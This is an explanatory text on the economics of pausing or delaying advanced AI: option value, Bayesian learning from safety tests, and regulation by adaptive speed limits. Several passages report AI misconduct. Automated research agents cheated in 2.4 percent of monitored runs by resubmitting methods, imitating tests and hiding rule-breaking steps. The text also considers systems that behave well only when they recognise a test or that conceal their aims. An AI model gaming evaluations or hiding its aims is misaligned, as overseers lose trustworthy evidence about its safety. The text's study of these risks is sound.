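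The more important difference is the danger during the pause. Bostrom's late pause exposes people mainly to ordinary mortality, while Gan's exposes them to a powerful model that may already be working against its developers. Better containment would narrow this gap. At month 17, a pause that moved the freed computing power to safety research would leave total risk unchanged if the laboratory also cut the state hazard by about a third during the pause. It might do that by withdrawing its strongest models from use or limiting what they can access. Nobody has measured how much such measures would reduce the hazard, either.

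The two models also differ in when the danger occurs. Gan counts no hazard after the takeoff period ends, so knowledge gained near the end can do little to reduce risk. In Bostrom's model, all of the AI risk comes with the launch, which follows the pause. Gan finds that late delays can lower total risk if the danger continues after the takeoff period.

The choice between the two standards of value matters less here than it did for whether to launch at all. A year's delay deprives about 2.5 percent of living people of their chance to benefit from superintelligence. If an early pause lowered the risk of extinction from 75 to 15 percent, even someone who cared only about people alive today would readily accept that loss.

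### Evidence on safety research

To settle the question of timing, researchers would need to know how quickly safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and how many of its results still hold for stronger models. The best recent evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents do the research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. A separate program scored the retrained models on test questions the agents never saw and rejected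 any model that had lost general ability.

For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on another test they had not optimized for. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. People submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and on all seven the agents outperformed the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

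The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results, which the people could not, and because each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Still, the agents' ability to improve safety methods cheaply, for days, without human guidance is evidence for Bostrom's view that stronger models will accelerate the work. However, the main experiments used only one research model, so they don't show how much productivity rises from one model generation to the next.

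The same experiments offer some evidence for Gan's assumption that knowledge carries over. Methods that the agents developed on a small model still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In an early trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 also retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 training examples, and the retrained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems. But a model five times as large is not necessarily much more capable, and most of the models in the study are far weaker than the AI at the start of Gan's scenario. Methods that the agents tuned to a single test did not generalize well even at the original size.

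All of this concerns failures that researchers can already measure. *Automated Researchers* contrasts them with harder problems, such as supervising an AI on tasks that people cannot check, or finding out what it knows but does not reveal. If the most serious danger lies in the harder problems, faster progress on measurable failures has limited benefit. Suppose that half of safety work concerns measurable failures, and that AI makes this half ten times as fast but leaves the other half unchanged. The whole program then takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is only 1.8 times as fast, which is less than the tripling in Gan's table.

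Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the slow part is substantial. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people and AI agents create benchmarks together and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting the agents from a human idea brought no improvement. The results are compatible, because people had already chosen the failures and the tests in Chen's experiment. Agents may need much more help deciding which score matters than improving it.

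*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious worry. A company might use AI agents to gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and hand over more of the research each time. The paper argues that this could produce catastrophically misleading assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, because errors in automated research are likely to be harder to find than human ones. Developers would then overestimate S in Gan's equation and end a pause believing that it had removed most of the hazard when it had removed much less.

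Small signs of the problem have already appeared. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and found cheating in 2.4 percent of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Cheating at this rate is manageable when a monitor can catch it. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a benchmark for locating such tricks, but current agents do not do well enough on it.

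The evidence so far supports part of each author's position. Stronger models do seem to make some safety research more productive, and the results have carried over to larger models in the few cases tested. In Gan's model, that combination favors an early pause, because delaying the pause helps noticeably only if early knowledge also fades. Bostrom could reply that these experiments do not measure the knowledge most likely to fade, such as how to control a system that understands its situation better than its overseers do.

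A developer who can't tell which view is right should also compare how much risk each mistake would add. If productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, pausing at the start instead of at month 9.2 raises the risk from 27 percent to 30. If productivity stays constant and knowledge lasts, Gan's equations imply that waiting until month 9.2 raises the risk from 15 percent to about 24. Under these assumptions, pausing too late adds about three times as much risk as pausing too early.

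## Option value: waiting, learning and irreversible choices

Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to make it safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is before they commit to it. Economists call this benefit option value, which is the extra worth of keeping later choices open when people may learn something before making them.

The idea of option value began with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development whose consequences are uncertain. If better information will arrive later, developing the land now gives up the chance to use that information. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to business, where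 a firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls.

### A deployment that might be harmful

Suppose a developer has finished an AI system that has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Deploying it is worth +10 if it is safe and −50 if it is not (all numbers here are invented), so deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Never deploying is worth 0. Deployment is irreversible, and payoffs that arrive one period later are worth 95 percent as much.

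The value of waiting one period depends on what people learn in the meantime:

- If they learn the truth, they deploy only a safe system, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55.
- If they have a test that catches half of unsafe systems and passes every safe one, waiting is worth 0.95 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 50), or about 6.2.
- If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a period later. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so they should deploy now.

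Little is lost by waiting in this example, so even a poor test can justify the delay. A test that caught only 5 percent of unsafe systems would be enough. A test that caught half of them would justify waiting even if it wrongly rejected a quarter of the safe systems.

Information has value here only if it could change the decision. With these payoffs, deployment is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below one in six. A test that could raise the estimated chance from 10 percent to at most 15 percent would be worth nothing, because the developer would deploy regardless of the result.

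Economists have measured option value in two ways. Arrow and Fisher's measure is 8.55 − 3.8 = 4.75, the value of learning for someone who waits. They saw it as a correction for people who ignore the chance to learn and would therefore compare 4 with 3.8 and deploy at once. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 8.55 − 4 = 4.55, the net gain from waiting. It is smaller by 0.2, the value lost by postponing the original gamble. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treated the two measures as equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them as above.

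Deploying now can be right even though Arrow and Fisher's measure is never negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress this because critics had confused the value of learning with the overall case for preservation. If the chance of harm were only 0.5 percent, deploying now would be worth 9.7 and waiting to learn the truth would be worth 9.45. Learning would still have some value, but less than the value lost by delaying.

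Option value does not require risk aversion. The calculations above add up expected payoffs, so they apply to someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed payoff of 4 and a gamble with an expected value of 4.

Option value is also separate from the benefit of making a technology safer. Suppose safety research halves the chance of harm to 5 percent without showing whether this particular system is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50) = 6.65, slightly more than with the test that catches half of unsafe systems. Both prevent half of the harmful deployments, but the research also makes those systems useful instead of just keeping them out of use.

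### Danger during the wait

Delay can close options too. During a delay, people die, a careful developer may lose its lead, and other dangers continue. Supporters of delay can reply that it is still justified if what people learn from waiting outweighs the harm.

Suppose that deploying a safe or unsafe system would end some other danger, and that during the wait this danger has a probability x of causing a catastrophe worth −50. Waiting to learn the truth is then worth

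8.55 × (1 − x) − 50x,

which equals 4 when x is 7.8 percent. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of 0.081, or about 0.7 percent a month if the wait lasts a year. With the test that catches half of unsafe systems, the break-even point is 3.9 percent. Both are far above the background hazard of 0.1 percent a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. A danger that would continue after deployment does not count against waiting at all.

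Ordinary deaths can matter much more, depending on whose interests count. In Bostrom's go/no-go choice, people can either live 40 more years or gamble on living 1,400. Suppose that waiting a year would reveal for certain whether a launch would succeed. About 2.5 percent of people would die during that year and miss their chance at the 1,400. Without discounting, waiting would raise life expectancy only if the risk of failure were above about 46 percent.

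In Bostrom's model, some delays are worthwhile at much lower risks because they make the launch safer. Safety work can make a launch succeed that would otherwise have failed, which gives people 1,400 years of life, whereas learning that a launch would fail preserves only 40 years. For someone who values future generations, waiting for a perfect test would also be justified at much lower risks.

People in urgent need may also have reason not to wait. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the usual case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognize, but it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later (a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution).

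Losing a lead affects the developer and the world differently. Suppose that while a careful developer waits, a rival may deploy the same system untested. If the rival's deployment would bring the world the same benefits and harms as the developer's own, waiting is better for the world unless the rival is at least 96 percent likely to deploy. For a developer who would lose all the benefit to the rival but share the harm, waiting stops being the better choice when that probability reaches 34 percent. The lead matters more to the world if the rival's system is more dangerous.

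### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the example to a whole economy, in which many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

In their numerical example, they assume a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year, so its hazard rate λ starts at 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent a year. Each year without a disaster makes a dangerous technology less likely, and λ falls. A sector should adopt once the extra output it gains each year exceeds

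λ × η × (the present value of the loss from being unable to switch back),

where η is the chance that it cannot. They assume that η is one half, that the damage in each sector is one to five times what the sector produces, and that the discount rate r is 4 percent. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the table applies their equations to two growth rates for the new one.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Same, 3.8% growth |
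|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should take more than 40 years, even though the planner is risk-neutral. At the lower growth rate, 78 percent of sectors should have adopted after 40 years, but only 32 percent if no sector could ever switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. This effect is especially strong here because the 3.8 percent growth rate is close to the discount rate. When the damage is smaller than the technology's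 output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The long delay depends mainly on the assumption that people learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. The disaster in their model causes harm but leaves the world intact, so the figures fit a serious misuse of AI better than extinction.

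### Learning by doing

Many developers believe that people learn about AI mainly by using it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to address AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn".

In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann noted that the case for some development becomes stronger if people can learn only through development. An oil company, for example, can find out whether there is oil under the seabed only by drilling. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental decisions were usually more like this second case.

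*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies this to AI in a two-period model. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of possible uses that have adopted AI. Society therefore learns nothing without adoption, and learns for certain whether AI is harmful if every possible use adopts it.

To see why it matters whether people can withdraw the technology, suppose that the payoffs of +10 and −50 now arrive in each of the two periods:

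| | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | 12.55 | 7.8 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If withdrawal is possible, the developer should deploy now, even if waiting would also reveal whether the system is harmful. The first period is worth 4 on average, and the developer can stop before the second if the system proves harmful. Waiting is best only if withdrawal is impossible and people can learn whether the system is harmful without deploying it.

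Gans also finds that deployment can be right at unfavorable odds. At a 25 percent chance of harm, the first period has an expected value of −5, but what people learn makes the second worth about 7.1. With these payoffs, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 17 percent without learning to 28 percent with it. (The formula in Gans's 2024 draft gives a higher figure because of a sign error.)

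If withdrawal is impossible, the effect depends on how optimistic the planner is at the start. An optimistic planner, who would have deployed anyway, becomes more cautious. A somewhat pessimistic one may deploy on a limited scale to learn more. In the example, when the chance of harm is 18 percent, the best first step is to deploy at about 45 percent of full scale.

Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can survive and respond to. After an existential catastrophe, there is no second period in which to apply what was learned, even if the developer could technically have switched the system off. Learning by doing can reduce existential risk only if smaller failures give warning first.

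The amount of deployment people need in order to learn also matters. The original example has a single payoff and no possibility of withdrawal. In that example, if a trial at 1 percent of full scale revealed the truth, running it and then deciding about the rest would be worth 8.5, almost as much as learning the truth by waiting. If the chance of discovering harm is proportional to scale, as in Gans's model, the best trial covers about half of full scale and the plan is worth only 5.1.

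*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies how large a trial of an AI system should be. It assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial and that the first users provide the most information. If the expected benefits of an immediate release exceed the expected harms, the developer should release the system to everyone. Otherwise, a limited trial is worthwhile because it may show that the system is safe enough to release.

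Suppose that the chance of harm is 25 percent, the two periods count equally, and a successful trial reveals whether the technology is harmful. If a trial on 1 percent of the population is certain to succeed, the best trial covers 1 percent. If the chance of success is instead the square root of the share of people included, so that only full release is certain to succeed, the best trial covers 56 percent.

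| | How people learn | Whether they can withdraw the technology | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | With time, however little they use it | Not in half of cases | Adopt over several decades |
| Gans, withdrawal possible | Only through use | Yes | Adopt at once unless harm is too likely |
| Gans, withdrawal impossible | Only through use | No | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, run a limited trial if somewhat pessimistic |
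| Guerreiro and colleagues | Through use, with the first users most informative | Yes | Run a limited trial if immediate release looks harmful, then decide |

### Harms at scale and deployments that last

Some harms may appear only when very many people use a system. Gans points out that laboratory tests can find a system's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behavior in response. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first but have much broader effects after everyone has used it for a while. Delaying the algorithm to run laboratory tests would not reveal those broader effects.

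The usual reply is to expand in stages. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. This works if harms show up at small scale, but his formal model assumes that small experiments usually miss them. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that some harms also take time to appear. Slow expansion can help, but a long trial with few users would miss a harm that needs both time and wide use to appear, and so would a short trial with many users.

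If a harm appears only at full deployment and no research can detect it beforehand, option value provides no reason to wait. The developer has to choose between accepting the risk and giving up the technology. In the original example, deployment is still worth 4 at a 10 percent chance of harm, but at 20 percent it is worth −2 and the developer should never deploy.

A long period without disasters may also be misleading. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a developer who becomes slightly more optimistic whenever nothing goes wrong, and who always stays just optimistic enough to continue. A regulator with the same beliefs but more concern for the public would stop. In their example, a developer who bears half of the damage would deploy at any chance of harm below 29 percent, while society should deploy only below 17 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo warn that this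 pattern is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as with pandemics and market crashes.

Other deployments are hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman mention language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after they were clearly harming students' learning. A developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded. Irreversibility strengthens the case for learning about a model before deploying it, and gives developers a reason to make withdrawal easier.

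If the developer in the original example could withdraw a harmful system after a tenth of the damage, the loss would be 5 instead of 50. Deploying now would then be worth 8.5, almost the same as waiting to learn for certain whether the system is safe. Waiting for the test that catches half of unsafe systems would be worth less, about 8.3, even with the same ability to withdraw. Gans adds that withdrawal is easier when there is an alternative to use, and recommends public support for alternative AI designs. His cautionary example is nuclear power, where military priorities shaped the choice of reactors at the expense of safer and more efficient designs.

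### Whether anyone uses the option

An option has value only if whoever holds it later is willing to use it. A company might wait for a test, receive a bad result, and deploy anyway because it has already spent so much or fears a competitor.

This weakens the case for waiting, but less than one might expect. If decision-makers would ignore a bad result half the time, waiting for a perfect test would still be worth about 6.2 in the example. Waiting would be worse than immediate deployment only if they ignored bad results more than 96 percent of the time. The margin is wide because the delay itself reduces the value by only 0.2, and it would shrink if waiting were dangerous.

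Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule that makes trial results harder to ignore. A regulator first decides whether to allow full release or require a limited trial, then approves or withdraws the system based on the trial's results. They prefer this to taxes on expected harm because developers tend to be more optimistic than regulators and can misreport their beliefs to lower their tax. Even a small disagreement about risk can change the decision. In the case where a 25 percent chance of harm means the trial should cover 56 percent of the population, a developer who put the chance at 20 percent would release the system to everyone.

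Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a recent example of a company voluntarily restricting a release. The project, announced in April 2026, gave limited access to the Claude Mythos model so that people could learn about the risks before wider deployment. In the paper's model, however, a developer who bears only part of the harm chooses a larger trial than society would, so regulators may not be able to rely on such restraint.

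Later decision-makers could also make the opposite mistake and refuse to deploy a system that has proved safe. A temporary pause might create a bureaucracy or a public mood that makes the pause permanent. In the example, this mistake would lose more than the other, because it gives up the full benefit of 10 in the most likely case. Even with a perfect test, waiting would be worse than deploying now if the chance of a permanent refusal were above 53 percent.

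## Choosing a rule that responds to evidence instead of a date

A government that announces an 18-month pause has picked a date before knowing what anyone will learn during it. It could instead announce which findings would end the pause early and which would extend it. Decision theorists call this a policy, meaning a rule that specifies what to do for each state of the evidence. A ceiling on monthly risk is also a policy because, as Gan notes, it fixes the hazard and lets the delay adjust.

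If gathering evidence has no downside, the best policy is never worse than the best fixed date, because the developer can ignore the evidence and keep to that date. But the best policy is harder to find, because the value of waiting today depends on what the developer will do with tomorrow's results, which in turn depends on the results after that.

### Reasoning backward

The developer in the option-value example has a system with a 10 percent chance of being harmful, worth +10 if safe and −50 if not. A test catches half of unsafe systems and passes every safe one. In this version, the developer can repeat the test. Each round takes one period, costs 0.5, and independently catches half of the unsafe systems that remain. A payoff one period later is worth 95 percent as much as the same payoff now.

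In decision theory, the state is everything about a situation that affects what happens next. Here the developer can't observe the important part of the state, whether the system is safe, so they have to work with a belief about it, given by the chance p that the system is harmful. The developer can deploy the system, abandon it, or test it again. A failed test proves the system is harmful. If p starts at 10 percent, one pass lowers it to 5.3 percent and a second to 2.7 percent.

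Let V(p) be the value of holding belief p and making the best choices from then on. Then

V(p) = max { 10 − 60p, 0, −0.5 + 0.95 × (1 − p/2) × V(p′) }.

The three terms are the values of deploying, abandoning and testing. The system passes the next test with probability 1 − p/2, and the belief then becomes p′ = p/(2 − p). If it fails, the developer abandons it and gets nothing.

This is an example of a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The general form is

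V(x) = max over actions a of { u(x, a) + d × E[V(x′)] },

where x is the current state (or belief), u is this period's payoff, d is the weight on the next period, and E[V(x′)] is the expected value of the state that follows. In words, a situation is worth the best available sum of what one gets now and what the next situation will be worth. If an action could cause extinction, the second term also has to be multiplied by the chance of surviving the period.

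V appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it by starting where the choice is obvious and working backward. After three passes, the chance of harm is 1.4 percent, and the developer should clearly deploy. We can use the value at that point to calculate the value of testing after two passes, then after one, and so on.

| Tests passed | Chance of harm | Value of deploying | Value of testing again | Best action |
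|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 8.4 | 8.1 | Deploy |
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Test |
| 0 | 10% | 4.0 | 6.0 | Test |

In the solution, the developer should deploy if it believes the chance of harm is below 3.7 percent, keep testing if it believes the chance is between 3.7 and 76 percent, and abandon the system if it believes the chance is above 76 percent. Without the option to test, deploying would be worthwhile at any chance of harm below 17 percent, so having that option makes the standard for deployment much stricter.

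The policy is worth 6.0, compared with 4.0 for deploying immediately. Deploying two periods from now regardless of the results would be worth only 3.6, even if the tests cost nothing.

A real developer's state would include capability A, safety knowledge S, available computing power and the position of rivals. These variables have far too many combinations to solve the problem exactly, but the solution is still a boundary between situations in which to continue and those in which to stop.

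### What a good record proves

The developer in the example has a test. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the easiest evidence to get is that it still hasn't happened, and that evidence is surprisingly weak.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of survival is e^(−H). Suppose someone starts with even odds between no hazard and a hazard rate of 1 percent a month. The probability of a year without catastrophe is 1 under the safe hypothesis and e^(−0.12), or 0.887, under the dangerous one. Surviving the year therefore lowers the chance of the dangerous hypothesis from 50 percent to 0.887/1.887, or 47 percent. The same year would be much stronger evidence against a hazard rate of 10 percent a month, lowering its chance from 50 percent to 23 percent.

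The probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 50 to 5 percent when H reaches ln 19, or 2.94. That takes about two and a half years at a risk of 10 percent a month and almost 25 years at 1 percent a month. If the hypothesis were true, the world would have had a 95 percent chance of ending before anyone could become that confident it was false.

Survival is the strongest evidence against the highest hazard rates, but those rates can still account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose someone gives equal probability to hazard rates of zero, 1 percent and 10 percent a month. After a year without a catastrophe, the 10 percent rate has only a 14 percent chance of being right, but it still accounts for more than three quarters of the average hazard, which is 1.8 percent a month.

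A good record also comes from the systems people had at the time, so it may be weak evidence about stronger ones. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of 18 months, and the chance of getting through the first 15 months without a catastrophe is 71 percent. Someone who initially considered this scenario and no danger at all equally likely should therefore still give the scenario a 41 percent chance after 15 months without a catastrophe. If the scenario is correct, the next three months carry a 65 percent risk of catastrophe.

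In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. Those lessons may support their judgment, but the lack of a catastrophe adds little. Three years without one would lower the probability of the 1 percent monthly hazard only from 50 percent to 41 percent.

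The absence of near misses can be better evidence of safety than the absence of a catastrophe alone. Suppose that a world with a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a month would also have serious near misses at a rate of 10 percent a month. A year with neither would lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50 percent to 21 percent, whereas counting only the absence of a catastrophe would lower it to 47 percent. This works only if somebody would notice and report the near misses, and if the catastrophe is the kind that gives warning. An AI system that concealed its aims might produce no near misses.

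### Bostrom's safety tests

Bostrom adds deliberate tests to his model of a pause after AGI arrives. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is. The probability that launching it would cause a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and Bostrom treats all seven as equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and later more slowly, on the same schedule as in his earlier scenarios.

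A test takes place each time safety work has cut the risk by 20 percent since the last test. The system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker updates the seven probabilities using Bayes' rule and chooses whether to launch or wait. Bostrom solves the problem by reasoning backward in steps of about 18 days.

A single such test is crude but useful. By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers it to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. Bostrom notes that the tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Three passes in a row are 91 times as likely with a constant 10 percent risk as with an 80 percent risk, but only 1.4 times as likely as with a 20 percent risk.

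The table shows the average delays if AGI is already available and safety progress slows to 5 percent a year after the first 1.3 years. For comparison, it includes the best pause in Bostrom's earlier model, where the decision-maker knows the risk from the start.

| True risk when the pause begins | Average delay with tests | Best delay if the risk is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 years | None |
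| 5% | 1.7 years | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 4.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 7.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 95% | 8.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 99% | 8.9 years | 6.3 years |

A rule that responds to evidence delays even a system with a 1 percent risk by more than a year, because nobody yet knows that it is so safe. It delays a very dangerous system much longer, whereas a fixed date would delay both equally.

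Bostrom also compares the policy with the best fixed pause for someone who has the same initial uncertainty but no tests. These are four of his eight scenarios:

| When AGI arrives, and safety progress after the early burst | Best fixed pause | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 5% a year | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
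| Now, 10% a year | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| In 5 years, 5% a year | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| In 20 years, 10% a year | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing can make a launch policy less cautious. If AGI is available now and safety work continues at 10 percent a year, tests shorten the average pause by two years and slightly raise the average risk at launch. The policy is still better, because it stops people from waiting six years to launch systems that have repeatedly passed the tests.

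The gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to infrequent and insensitive tests. Under his assumptions, the tests in the first scenario take place about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years and 6 years into the pause. More frequent tests would help, but the model may also overstate how much testing helps. It treats test results as independent, so each pass adds evidence. If a system can recognize a test and behave well during it, ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

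Bostrom also stresses that, as with any option, the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to let the results decide.

### Choosing a rule without probabilities

Giving seven risk levels equal probabilities is an assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) avoids assigning such probabilities for a regulator who has to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. It considers 13 possibilities, which differ in, for example, how productive safety work is and how well its results carry over to stronger models. For each rule under each possibility, it calculates how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the rule that would be best if the regulator knew that possibility was true. This excess is called regret, and the regulator picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

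Of the two pauses compared earlier in Gan's scenario, the one at the start is better by this standard. Its largest regret is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the pause at month 9.2. But pausing at the start is still a fixed rule, and a laboratory that could find out early whether its safety knowledge was losing value might do better by using that information to decide when to pause.

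### When the developer knows more

So far, we have assumed that whoever sees the evidence also makes the decision and cares about all the consequences. In practice, an AI company usually knows more about its systems than a regulator does, and may want to go further than the public does. Its private knowledge can then make the public worse off.

The developer who bears only half of the damage would, again, deploy at any chance of harm below 29 percent. If the chance is 30 percent and the developer has no further information, it does not deploy, and society gets 0. If the developer has a private test that catches 10 percent of unsafe systems, a pass lowers the chance of harm to just under 28 percent. The developer then deploys any system that passes, and society's expected result is −6.5. Society gains only if the test catches more than 53 percent of unsafe systems.

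A long run without disasters can mislead a developer in the same way. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern weak optimism, and conclude in the 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* that "a little learning is dangerous". They find Sam Altman's case for learning through release reassuring only if regulation is strict.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how much a technology may grow in each period. In their model, the technology is either beneficial, so more of it is better, or harmful, so more of it is worse. People learn about it both by expanding it and by waiting. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn privately or exactly how eager the developer is. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume only that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does.

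The regulator sets each period's cap at the level it would judge best if it controlled the technology directly and had only public evidence. It works out that level by the kind of backward reasoning described above. The developer can choose any level up to the cap without paying tax, but is forbidden to exceed it. Future caps change as public evidence improves or worsens.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology directly, whatever the developer learns and however eager it is. No other rule can guarantee more, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

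In the proof that society never does worse, a developer stays below the cap only because it has received bad news or wants to wait for more information. Society is more cautious than the developer, so it would have held back for the same reasons and benefits from the restraint. In the example with a 10 percent chance of harm, a regulator who can't learn more would allow full deployment, which is worth 4 to society. That value rises to 6.5 if the developer has a private test that catches half of unsafe systems, and to 9 if the developer knows whether the system is safe.

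At a 30 percent chance of harm, the cap is zero, which prevents the loss of 6.5 from the weak test. The cap also blocks a developer who knows for certain that the system is safe, and society then loses a benefit of 10. The regulator can't simply exempt developers who say they are certain, because a developer who is only slightly optimistic would say so too.

Despite its name, the rule limits how far the technology may advance by each date. A developer who held back for a year could then jump to the cap in one period. The jump is harmless in the model, where damage depends on the level and not on how fast the developer reached it. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, the regulator would need a separate limit on the size of each jump.

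### A rule the regulator will keep

A regulator also has to want to follow the rule later. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well against every possible developer and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo identify three ways in which a rule can fail this test:

- **The developer acts strategically.** A developer who expects the regulator to revise the rule may stop early to get more lenient terms, or continue in order to influence what comes next. Economists know a similar problem from monopolies, whose customers refuse to pay today's price if they expect a lower one tomorrow.
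- **The regulator rules out some possibilities.** The regulator may have adopted the rule to guard against a certain kind of developer, and later discover that it faces a different kind.
- **The technology moves on.** At a higher level of technology, the regulator may no longer have any reason to carry out what it had planned.

The adaptive speed limit avoids all three. The cap in each period is already what the regulator would choose at that point, given the evidence, so the regulator has no reason to change it. If the developer stops early, the regulator can infer that the developer has seen something worrying, which is no reason to offer easier terms.

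Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that this is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee if the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Other rules can match the guarantee, but they aren't time-consistent. For example, a regulator could combine the same cap with a payment that grows as the developer approaches the cap. The payment might persuade a developer who had received bad news to continue, so the regulator would later want to cancel it.

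The regulator in this theorem always has the same goals. A real regulator may give in to lobbying or answer to a new government with different priorities. Time-consistency removes one reason to break a promise, but does not protect against these pressures.

### From a tax and a quota to a speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo reached a related result in 2024 for a regulator whose beliefs stay fixed while the developer learns by advancing the technology. In that case, the best rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development, and a hard quota beyond which all development must stop. If the regulator learns too, the quota should change with the regulator's beliefs.

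The quota is necessary because a developer who becomes slightly more optimistic can pay an ordinary tax on each unit of development and still go further than society would like. In one example, the possible loss to society has no limit if society is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer, even though the developer is risk-averse too. A tax that rises steeply enough can also work, and the quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

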